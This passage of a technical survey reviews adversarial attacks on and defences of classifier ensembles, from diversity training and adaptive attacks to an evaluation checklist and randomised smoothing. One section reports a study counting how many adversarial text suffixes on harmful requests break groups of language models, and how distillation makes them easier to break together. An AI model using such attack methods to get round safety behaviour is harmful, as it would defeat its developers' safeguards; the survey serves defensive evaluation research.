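To compute the second term, the method takes each member's predicted probabilities, removes the one for the correct label, and scales the rest into a vector of length one. These vectors are the columns of $\tilde{M}$. The determinant is 1 if they are all orthogonal and 0 if any two are identical. On a picture of a dog, one member might give 70% to "dog" and 10% each to "car", "frog" and "ship", while the others spread their remaining probability over different labels. An attack that changes the first member's answer to "frog" should then have less effect on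 the others.

The first term, $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F})$, is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it rewards less confident predictions. Pang and colleagues prove that the second term has no effect without it, because members that give 100% probability to the right label leave none for the wrong labels, where their predictions could differ.

Against projected gradient descent with a budget of 0.01, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4%. Training with the entropy term alone reached 43.2%, about four fifths of the gain. Pang and colleagues show that the entropy term affects the averaged prediction much like label smoothing, a common technique that trains networks to be less than fully certain, and find that it also increases diversity on its own. But less certain predictions can make the gradient harder for an attack to follow without moving the boundary between labels. The attack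 also took only ten steps, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated ADP.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, worked on the gradients directly. If two members' losses rise in the same direction, a change that fools one will probably fool the other. Their gradient alignment loss, or GAL, therefore penalises similar directions:

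$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L_i + \lambda \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\nabla_x L_a, \nabla_x L_b)\big)$$

The logarithm of summed exponentials smoothly approximates the largest cosine between any two members' gradients, so training puts the most weight on the most similar pair. Ideally, two members' gradients would point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Five gradients can't all be opposite to one another, and their average pairwise cosine can't fall below −0.25.

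Kariyappa and Qureshi attacked ensembles of five networks with examples made on a separate ensemble of five. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 pictures that one design classified correctly, under whichever of five attacks did the most damage:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.1 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| GAL | 82.4 | 35.0 | 5.6 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 82.9 | 59.9 | 38.6 |
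| Both | 80.5 | 66.9 | 54.2 |

GAL clearly helps at the smaller budget, but tripling the budget removes nearly all of its benefit. One likely reason is that GAL separates the gradients at the training pictures, while a larger budget lets the attacker move far from those pictures, to where the gradients may line up again. Training on other models' adversarial examples helped much more, and adding GAL to it helped further. All these figures are for attackers who can't see the weights, so they don't show how well GAL resists a white-box attack.

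### Keeping different non-robust features

Yang and colleagues argue that ADP and GAL measure the wrong kind of diversity, because members can have different second choices, or different gradients at one point, and still rely on the same non-robust features. Their method, DVERGE, is designed to find those features and make each member use different ones.

Take three members, A, B and C, a picture of a car and a picture of a dog. DVERGE searches within the perturbation budget around the car for a picture that produces nearly the same activity in one of A's hidden layers as the dog does. The result looks like a car to a person, but A classifies it as a dog. The method then trains B and C to call it a car. It does the same with pictures made from B and from C, and every member takes a training step in each round. The objective for member $i$ is

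$$\min_{f_i} \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j \neq i} L_{f_i}\big(x'_{j}(x, x_s),\, y_s\big)$$

where $x_s$ is the car, $y_s$ is its label, $x$ is the dog and $x'_j$ is the picture made from member $j$.

The sum leaves out $j = i$, so no member trains on its own weaknesses. B can keep a non-robust feature as long as A and C don't depend on it, which is how DVERGE avoids most of the accuracy loss caused by adversarial training. Yang and colleagues report that DVERGE nearly eliminated the transfer of adversarial examples between members, and that adding members kept improving robustness against transferred attacks.

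But DVERGE also leaves each member easy to fool on its own. An attacker who can see all the weights faces roughly the same situation as in the orthogonal example above, where attacks don't transfer between members but a slightly larger change fools their average. So Yang and colleagues add adversarial training to DVERGE when they want robustness against white-box attacks.

### Why smoother members can transfer more

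*TRS* (2021) extends GAL's idea. For every pair of members, its loss penalises gradients that are similar, as GAL does, and also gradients that change quickly as the picture changes. The second penalty addresses the problem with larger budgets, because two gradients that are orthogonal at the original picture and change slowly will still be nearly orthogonal a few steps into an attack.

TRS didn't do well in a later test. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked ensembles of three ResNet-18s with adversarial examples made on separate networks. Ordinary ensembles got 30.3% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right and TRS ensembles 30.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, TRS ensembles got 12.3% right, compared with 15.2% for ordinary ones. The researchers used default settings, so tuning TRS might have improved its results.

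Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues studied a different kind of smoothness. TRS limits how fast the gradient changes, whereas a low Lipschitz constant limits the size of the gradient itself. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, so when $L$ is low, a small perturbation can't move the output far. This makes a single network more robust, but they found that lowering the constant also made adversarial examples transfer more between networks.

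To explain this, they use a bound. Suppose an attacker alters a picture to fool network $F$, and the losses of both $F$ and $G$ are $L$-Lipschitz. Each loss can change by at most $L\epsilon$, so the gap between the two can grow by at most $2L\epsilon$:

$$\text{gap after the attack} \;\leq\; 2L\epsilon + \text{gap before}$$

A smaller $L$ forces the two networks to respond more alike, but it also keeps either loss from rising much, so the bound doesn't prove that more examples will transfer. The measure of transfer may matter too, since it counts only examples that have already fooled $F$. If $F$ is smooth, most of these pictures started near its boundary, and they may be near $G$'s boundary as well.

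Smoothing still improved the ensembles overall. On the test where one, three and nine ordinary networks scored between 16% and 17%, the same numbers of smoothed networks scored 26.2%, 26.4% and 27.5%. Adding members didn't improve either kind much.

The remedy, LOTOS, makes the smoothed members less alike. Each layer of a network amplifies some directions of its input more than others, and an attacker does best to change the input along those directions. LOTOS adds a penalty when one member's layer responds strongly to the direction that another member's layer amplifies most. With LOTOS, an ensemble of three members scored 32.2% and an ensemble of nine scored 45.1%, the largest gain from extra members in any of these tests.

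The gain depends a lot on the design of the network. With batch normalisation, a common layer type that makes smoothness hard to control, LOTOS raised a three-member ensemble only from 35.2% to 36.3%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested the ensembles only against examples made on other networks, not against white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. In the dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) calls smoothness a "double-edged sword" for ensembles. The same increase in transfer is useful there for making a network forget some of its training data.

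Giving the members different weights doesn't seem to be enough either, because two networks can have quite different weights and still compute nearly the same thing. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a system that generates object detectors for self-driving cars, with a penalty for correlated weights. Some attacks, such as stickers on stop signs, still worked on detectors with different weights, so the researchers also gave each detector its own transformation of the camera picture.

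### Members that cover for each other

Synergy-of-Experts, which Cui and others published in 2022, is designed to let an ensemble answer correctly even when most of its members are wrong. Each member learns to estimate its own confidence along with the label, and the ensemble returns the answer of the most confident member. During training, each member can specialise in the adversarial examples it handles best, so no single network has to resist every attack. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* describes the method as close to a mixture of experts, a design that sends different inputs to different specialised networks.

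This raises the best possible result but also gives the attacker another target. An attacker has to fool two members to beat a majority vote among three. If the ensemble instead uses the answer of its most confident member, fooling one member may be enough, as long as the attack makes that member more confident than the others.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, keep the averaging and let members help each other during training. They start with three small ResNet-20 networks, a, b and c, and train them in these steps:

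1. They attack the average of all three networks with projected gradient descent, which gives one altered version of each picture.
2. Each network trains on that picture with its own loss and its own optimiser.
3. When network a trains, the method checks how much probability b and c give to the correct label, written $h_b$ and $h_c$.
4. It adds a penalty for any difference between a's outputs on the original and altered pictures, multiplied by $e^{\mu|h_b - h_c|}$. A similar term for unaltered pictures protects ordinary accuracy.

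If model b gives the correct label a probability of 90% and model c gives it 20%, then with $\mu = 5$ the multiplier is about 33. If b and c agree, it is 1. The multiplier is meant to make model a concentrate on pictures where the other two disagree, because a's answer decides the outcome there.

Li and colleagues compared this with the earlier methods, which they combined with adversarial training. All the attacks had full access to the ensemble and a budget of 0.031. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent (PGD) alone. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 pictures classified correctly:

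| Three ResNet-20 networks | Unaltered | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 79.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
| TRS | 80.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| ADP | 84.2 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| DVERGE | 85.4 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| Steps 1 and 2 only | 85.5 | 56.4 | not reported |
| Learning from Peers | 85.7 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

The most important result is in the fifth row, where training every member on adversarial examples made by attacking the ensemble's average output, with no diversity term, beat all four diversity methods by at least seven points under PGD. Some of that gap may come from differences in the training setup, since the members shared one optimiser under ADP, GAL and TRS.

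The full method adds 2.9 points to that baseline, but only 0.8 of them come from the disagreement between the other two members, since the ensemble scored 58.4% with the penalties but without the multiplier. The rest come from the penalties, which a single network could also use. Li and colleagues also found that raising $\mu$ improved accuracy against PGD but slightly lowered it against stronger attacks, which suggests that part of the PGD gain isn't real robustness.

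The experiments didn't include a single adversarially trained network of the same total size as the ensemble. Adversarial training benefits from larger networks, so one network three times as large as each member might do as well as the ensemble or better. Adding a fourth member raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.8% to 53.2%, but again without a comparison at equal size.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains two robust versions of a model that matches pictures with text, using a different kind of attack for each. Instead of keeping the two members different, it adds terms to the loss that transfer what each learns to the other and pull their weights together. This training may make each member stronger, but it probably also makes them easier to fool with the same picture.

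### Counting the attacks needed to break a group of models

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, so they don't show how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. For a given input, it is the smallest number of altered versions that together fool a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. If the chosen share is nine models out of ten, the score is 0.1 when one altered input fools all nine and 0.9 when each of the nine needs its own.

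Finding the exact minimum is usually infeasible, so a greedy search estimates it. The search attacks all the models jointly, removes the ones it fools, and repeats the attack on the rest until it has fooled enough models. This estimate can be too high, because a better attack might fool more models at once.

The first experiment used groups of 20 classifiers of handwritten digits. Groups whose members differed only in their random starting weights took fewer attacks to fool than groups whose members also differed in training data and design. In the next experiment, 20 varied classifiers learned from labels produced by one shared teacher model, a process called distillation. After distillation, fooling 85% of the group took noticeably fewer attacks, though each classifier was about as hard to fool as before.

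Language models gave a similar result. Here an attack was a string of text added to a harmful request, and it succeeded if another model judged the response harmful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested two groups before and after training them on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and again after further training on reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks per request:

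| Group | Share to break | Original | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Six models | all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Eight models | all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

For a vote, the rows for half the group matter most, because an attacker who can break half the members with one input can at least force a tie. Before any distillation, the six models, five of them from the Qwen family, were already close to that point, while the eight models, which came from five developers, were much harder to break together.

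Some of the decline may come from individual rather than shared weaknesses, because further training can make a model less likely to refuse, and then almost any attack will work on it. In a third group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lowered individual robustness by 5.3%, while the group measure, at 85% coverage, fell by 15.0%. Individual weakness therefore probably explains only part of the decline. A developer who picks open-weight models from several companies to make an ensemble diverse should also check whether they were trained on the same teacher model's outputs.

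## Attacks aimed at the whole ensemble, and how to test a defence

Like a single network, an ensemble takes in one picture and returns one label. An attacker who has every member's weights, and knows how the ensemble combines their answers, can therefore treat it as one large network and run an ordinary gradient attack on it. This is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Since 2017 such attacks have broken a series of ensemble defences, including several whose inventors had reported good results. Few of the attacks needed new techniques, and they succeeded largely because the inventors' tests had been too weak.

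### One step against three classifiers

Suppose classifiers A, B and C look at a picture of a dog. Each returns a score that is positive for "dog" and negative for "cat", and the ensemble averages the three. To keep the arithmetic short, the picture has only three pixels, and the attacker may change each by at most 4. The middle rows of this invented example are the gradients, which show how much a score rises when a pixel rises by 1:

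| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the original picture | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Effect of pixel 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effect of pixel 2 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Effect of pixel 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Score after lowering every pixel by 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.7 | −0.2 |

The attacker only needs the last column. The average score rises with every pixel, so the attacker lowers every pixel. One step of size 2 brings the average to −0.2, and the ensemble answers "cat". A and B still answer "dog", so the attacker has fooled the ensemble without fooling most of its members.

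A majority vote would still classify this picture correctly. A second step in the same direction uses up the budget and leaves A at 0.2 and B at 0.1, both still right, because most of the effect is on C, which is already wrong. Attacking only A and B together doesn't help either, because their gradients nearly cancel on the first two pixels, so the attack moves in the same direction as before.

The attack works better if the second step targets B alone. Raising pixel 1 by 2 and lowering the other two by 2 takes B from 0.5 to −1.5. C falls to −2.5 and A rises to 2.2, so the vote is two to one for "cat", and no pixel has changed by more than 4. Diversity training is designed to make gradients cancel in this way, which defeats an attack that weights all the members equally but not one in which the attacker chooses the weights.

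### Combined defences in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Their attacker knew the network, its weights and every defence in place, and searched for the smallest change that would get a wrong label past the whole system. They tried this on three combinations:

- Feature squeezing runs one network on the original picture, on a copy with fewer colours and on a smoothed copy. It rejects the picture if the outputs differ too much.
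- An ensemble of specialists has one classifier for all ten digits and 20 others that each know only some of them. If they disagree about a picture, the system has low confidence in its answer and can reject the picture.
- The third combination joins three detectors from unrelated papers and rejects a picture if any of them raises an alarm.

The attack beat feature squeezing and the specialists on every picture, and it also got past the three detectors. The table gives the average size of the change in straight-line distance, with each pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

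| Defence | Pictures | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Digits | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

Every combination of defences forced the attacker to make larger changes than an undefended network did. But the changes were still small, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs people could not see them.

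In the second row, the combination was, surprisingly, easier to beat than one of its parts. A picture that gets past the combined detector must produce similar outputs on all three copies, so it will nearly always fool the part that only reduces colours too. The attack on that part alone must therefore have missed smaller changes that would have worked. Reducing the number of colours removes gradient information, and He and colleagues' attack relied partly on finding successful pictures by chance.

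To explain why the three detectors added so little, He and colleagues made adversarial examples against each one and tried them on the others. Examples made against either of the first two fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so it was nearly redundant. The first two added more to each other, since examples made against one fooled the other only 43% or 51% of the time, depending on which was attacked.

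### Gradients that lead nowhere

A defence can stop a gradient attack without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. The examples are still close to the original picture, but the gradient no longer points towards them.

Simple rounding can cause this. Suppose a network's score for "dog" is 20 higher than its score for "cat". The probability of "cat" is then about two in a billion, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of "dog" to exactly 1. The calculated gradient may then be zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow. A small change to the picture might still reverse the scores, and an attacker who uses the scores instead of the probabilities can find it.

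Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the original papers had tried some kind of adaptive attack. The inventors of 12 of the defences accepted that the new attacks worked, and those of the other one didn't reply. Three of the 13 were ensembles, and these are their results on CIFAR-10, with budgets on a scale from 0 to 1:

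| Ensemble | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% (budget 0.01) | 0% (budget 0.01) |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% (budget 0.031) | under 5% (budget 0.031) |
| EMPIR | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% (budget 0.031) |

ADP, which trains members to have different second choices, looked robust because the original attacks stopped too early, after ten small steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three attempts per picture, each from a different random start, reduced it to 7%. For the remaining pictures, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that starts from a badly distorted picture the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original picture. Repeating that attack a few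 times reduced accuracy to 0%.

Pang and colleagues tested ADP with many attacks, but three of them were so alike that if one failed, the others probably would too. In their results at a budget of 0.02, ADP scored 30.4% and a leading adversarially trained network scored 27.8%. This was a warning sign, because a method that never trains on adversarial examples is unlikely to beat one that does. Yang and colleagues found another in an ADP ensemble of eight, which got 4.9% of pictures right under a white-box attack but only 0.4% when the adversarial examples came from other networks. An attacker with the weights can use those same examples, so the white-box attack should never do worse.

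In the ensemble with error-correcting codes, each member answers a yes-or-no question that splits the ten classes into two groups. A dog might have the code 0110 and a cat 1100, and the ensemble picks the class whose code is closest to its members' answers. Real codes are longer, so the ensemble can still pick the right class when a few members are wrong. The inventors reported nearly 40% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5, and took the fall in accuracy as evidence that the defence was genuine. But with that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then be right more than about 10% of the time.

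The cause was rounding errors in the code, which ruined the gradient. The code squeezed each member's score into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the result to probabilities and took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and used a more stable loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then got it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, from five random starts each, and keeping any successful adversarial example found along the way.

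EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision, one of them with only two bits. Rounding to two bits makes the output jump instead of changing smoothly, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. The inventors allowed for this by substituting an approximate gradient, but they didn't design an attack specifically for EMPIR. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and took 100 gradient steps. They expected to need a better attack, since attacking the average can waste effort on a network whose vote isn't needed. Their result is stronger than the table suggests, because they used less than a third of the original budget. They didn't isolate what had gone wrong in the original test, which used 40 steps.

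### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) introduced an ensemble made from the layers of a single network. It appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. The network receives several copies of the picture together, at different resolutions and with random noise, shifts and colour changes. A small classifier attached to each of several layers predicts the label. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the whole network label a dog as a car, the middle layers often still predict a dog.

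A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate by being very confident. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. Finally, it gives each class the third-highest of its adjusted scores, so one or two fooled layers can't decide the outcome. The idea comes from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

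Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. They also pointed out that attacks on their network produced recognisable changes, so an attack aimed at "cat" produced something like a cat, while attacks on most networks would produce meaningless noise. They argued that networks with this property will usually be robust.

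Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the gradients were misleading for two reasons. The random changes to the picture alter the gradient at every step. CrossMax also takes each class's score from a single layer, the one with the third-highest score for that class. When an attack changes that layer's score, a different layer may become third-highest, and the direction of attack changes again. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this effect as part of the defence.

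Their attack dealt with each problem in turn. Using the inventors' released code, they first repeated the AutoAttack test and got 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then took these steps:

1. Ordinary projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0% and 34.6%.
2. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that version and tried the resulting pictures on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 32.6% and 22.2%.
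3. They averaged the gradient over several random draws before each step, a technique called expectation over transformation. This brought accuracy to 27.5% and 19.5%.
4. They continued the attack on the real defence from these pictures, with repeated rounds. The first version of the paper reported final accuracies of 3.5% and 0.3%.

The last pair of numbers was wrong. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each repeated round of the attack measured its 8/255 budget from the previous round's altered picture instead of the original. The total change was about 16/255 after two rounds, 24/255 after three, and up to 160/255 after all 20, a change anyone can see. Zhang confirmed the mistake by email, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, acknowledged it publicly. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues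 report 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

Fort maintains that the defence has some real robustness. Using a stronger model with all 54 layers, Fort measured over 20% on CIFAR-100 and called the figure preliminary. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fort's figure is still less than half the original 48%, and a better attack could lower it further.

Fort also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. A lecture audience saw two altered pictures, a house that the model now called a road and a sea that it called a mountain, and mostly agreed with the model. The objection is fair in principle, since the 8/255 limit is only a convention. But the two pictures were selected, and the audience had to choose from a short list of classes. A larger test with randomly chosen pictures is needed to show how much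 of the lost accuracy this explains.

The recognisable changes were poor evidence of robustness. Attacks on many robust networks do produce such changes, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, a network can have this property and still be easy to fool. The result also casts doubt on another of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's claims. They used CrossMax to combine ten separately trained networks and found that, under two gradient attacks from AutoAttack with a budget of 6/255, the ensemble was 17 times as accurate on CIFAR-10 as one that combined them in the standard way. If CrossMax hides the gradient there too, an attack on the plain average of the ten networks might remove much of the gain.

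Randomness doesn't always hide an ensemble's weaknesses. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found that ordinary projected gradient descent could fail against a randomised ensemble of varied models unless the attacker averaged over the randomness. When the members shared one design and were trained in the ordinary way, the same attack worked without averaging because it found images that fooled every member.

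### An attack that reweights the members

In the example with three classifiers, the attacker had to decide which member to aim at. Yu, Gao and Xu automated this decision in *MORA* (2022), short for "model-reweighing attack". At each step, the attack calculates how strongly the ensemble's decision would respond to a small change in each member's output, and adjusts the members' weights accordingly. It works on ensembles that average probabilities, average scores or vote. A vote has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation.

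Yu, Gao and Xu give two reasons why earlier attacks made ensembles look more robust than they were. Most ensembles average their members' probabilities, which can hide the gradient when members are confident, as in the rounding example. Diversity training also makes the members' gradients partly cancel, so the combined gradient is small or misleading.

MORA lowered accuracy further than earlier attacks did on every ensemble defence in the study, often in far fewer steps. For most of the defences, accuracy was at or near 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 or 0.01 on CIFAR-100. The attack could fool ensembles of eight models that averaged their scores, including ADP, GAL and DVERGE, while most of the models still classified the input correctly.

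Li and colleagues measured much higher scores for the same diversity methods, but they combined those methods with adversarial training, so their results don't contradict these. The comparison suggests that adversarial training provided most of the robustness. Li and colleagues' scores may still be too high, because they come from AutoAttack, one of the attacks that MORA outperformed on ensembles.

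### Malware, network traffic and spam

Security software often uses ensembles, and its attackers work under different limits. Someone who alters a malicious program has to keep it running and harmful, but the changes don't have to be invisible to people. Many security classifiers are also built from decision trees, which give no gradient.

Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, built a test platform for this setting with 12 detectors, 15 attacks, eight defences and five datasets covering network intrusions, malware, encrypted malware traffic and spam on Twitter. Six of the attacks need no gradients. Others combine several attack methods, or several substitute models, and adjust the mixture to the defence. After an attack alters a detector's input features, the platform maps them back to values that a real file or connection could have.

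They found that neither ensembles nor existing forms of ensemble adversarial training reliably made detectors more robust against adaptive attackers. Some of the ensembles even mixed neural networks with decision trees, which are very different kinds of classifier. Some ensembles may still help against some attacks, but a company can't assume that its own will.

*CARE* also proposes a defence, which trains on several attacks at once and uses an automatic search to set each one's weight. It withstood all the attacks in the study, including the adaptive ones. But the same researchers designed the defence and the adaptive attacks, and the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their inventors' tests.

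### Where ensembles stand on the leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest known attack. In a copy of its CIFAR-100 table from April 2026, single networks took the first two places and an ensemble came third. The budget is 8/255:

| Entry | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, trained with 50 million synthetic pictures | 75.2% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
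| The same network with an added operation, MeanSparse | 75.1% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble | 83.1% | 41.91% | 41.80% |

MixedNUTS combines two networks, one of which is robust on its own. Its accuracy is less than a point below the leader's under attack and about eight points above it on unaltered pictures. The ensemble therefore seems to recover much of the ordinary accuracy lost in adversarial training, but the second network adds computation without adding robustness.

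An older copy of the table on Carlini's website, from about 2024, shows the same order on CIFAR-10. Two single networks led with 71.07% and 70.69%, and MixedNUTS had 69.71%. That copy is too old to show which model leads now.

The leaderboard doesn't show whether ensembles would beat single networks of equal size that use the same amount of computation. It lists each entry's design but doesn't rank entries by the computation they need, and the top ensemble differs from the top single networks in more than the number of members. MixedNUTS uses an extra network and still doesn't lead, so these standings give no reason to expect an ensemble to do better with equal computation.

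MeanSparse would have ranked first by two points under AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to the added operation removed that lead. The other two entries lost about a tenth of a point or less. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) found that the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences were similarly stable, with measured robustness changing by less than one point between a test with one strong attack and a test with 17. By contrast, the broken ensembles lost tens of points under improved attacks.

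### How to test an ensemble defence

No series of attacks can prove that a defence works. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that an efficient attack with any guarantee of finding adversarial examples would also solve the general problem of verifying neural networks, which is NP-hard, so probably no such attack exists. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower. The failures above suggest a procedure that would bring the figure closer to the truth:

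1. **State the threat model first.** It should give the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, which for a serious test includes every weight and the rule that combines the members. For malware, it should also say what the altered program must still do. At the end, a separate piece of code should compare each altered picture with the original. This would have caught the changes of 160/255.

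2. **Attack the full system.** The attack should cover the combining rule, any detector and any changes the system makes to the picture. If one part has no useful gradient, the tester can replace it with a smooth approximation while searching, then try the results on the real system. If the system is random, the tester should average the gradient over many draws. The tester should also vary the members' weights, as MORA does, because equal weights can make the gradients cancel.

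3. **Keep going until more steps stop helping.** For ADP this took 250 steps instead of ten. Several random starts help as well, but running several similar gradient attacks adds little.

4. **Check that the attack works when it has to.** With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the whole picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network still scored 16% under such an attack, which revealed gradient masking. A more demanding check is to retrain the network's last layer so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then see whether the attack finds it. The original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere passed this check only 60% of the time.

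5. **Try attacks that need no gradient.** If a black-box attack that only queries the system beats the gradient attack, the gradient is misleading. Random defences can defeat black-box attacks too, so a failure here means little unless the tester has dealt with the randomness.

6. **Try transferred examples.** They should come from each member alone, from a version of the ensemble with a simpler combining rule and from a separately trained copy. If they do more damage than the white-box attack, as happened with ADP, the white-box attack is too weak.

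7. **Count a picture as robust only if it survives everything.** Suppose one attack leaves 30% of pictures correctly classified and a second attack also leaves 30%. If only half of the survivors are the same pictures, robust accuracy is 15%.

8. **Compare the ensemble with one adversarially trained network of equal cost.** Three equal networks need about three times as much computation per picture as one, so the fair rival is a single network about three times as expensive to run. It should have the same training data and a similar amount of adversarial training, and it should face an equally thorough attack. Tests of ensembles often leave this comparison out, including the one by Li and colleagues. Without it, a developer can't tell whether the ensemble is more robust because its members differ or only because it is bigger.

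## Ensembles with a guaranteed or randomised defence

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size, called the certified radius, can alter the prediction for a given picture. These defences don't have to rely on attack tests. Ensembles can enlarge the certified radius, but the gain is smaller when their members are more alike. Another kind of defence picks one member at random for each picture, so the attacker can't know which network to fool.

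### Certifying a picture by adding noise

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in its standard form in 2019, can certify larger networks than exact methods can. It replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which returns the label that the original gives most often to noisy copies of the picture. The noise is Gaussian, so each number in the picture moves by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ (sigma). Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, used these steps:

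1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to calculate $p_A$, a lower bound on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return the label and its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

With $p_B$ as an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, the radius is

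$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The procedure sets $p_B$ to $1-p_A$, the highest value it could have. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when $p_A$ is 0.9 and 0.82 when $p_A$ is 0.95. These are straight-line distances, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

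The proof works because a small change to the picture moves its noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. If 90% of the copies are on the right side, the boundary is then 1.28 standard deviations of the noise away from the picture, or 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. Any shorter move leaves most of the copies on the right side.

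### Averaging networks before counting

The margin of a noisy copy is the leading label's score minus the runner-up's, and the copy gets the leading label whenever its margin is positive. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve whose average is 1.28 times its standard deviation, so 90% of them are positive. Averaging the scores of several similar networks leaves the average margin unchanged but cancels part of the variation. If the networks' variations are correlated, the variance shrinks by the same factor as for correlated votes.

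With five networks and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 60% of its original size. Just over 95% of the copies then get the leading label, and the radius grows from 0.64 to 0.83. Five uncorrelated networks would raise the radius to 1.43. At a correlation of 0.5, it would not exceed 0.91 however many networks were added.

If the wrong label leads on average, the ensemble gives the wrong answer more consistently and gets a larger certificate for it. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction won't change, even if it is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least a stated size.

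*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) introduced SWEEN, an early combination of smoothing and ensembles. Horváth and colleagues developed and tested the variance argument above. Z. Yang, L. Li and others published *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* in 2022.

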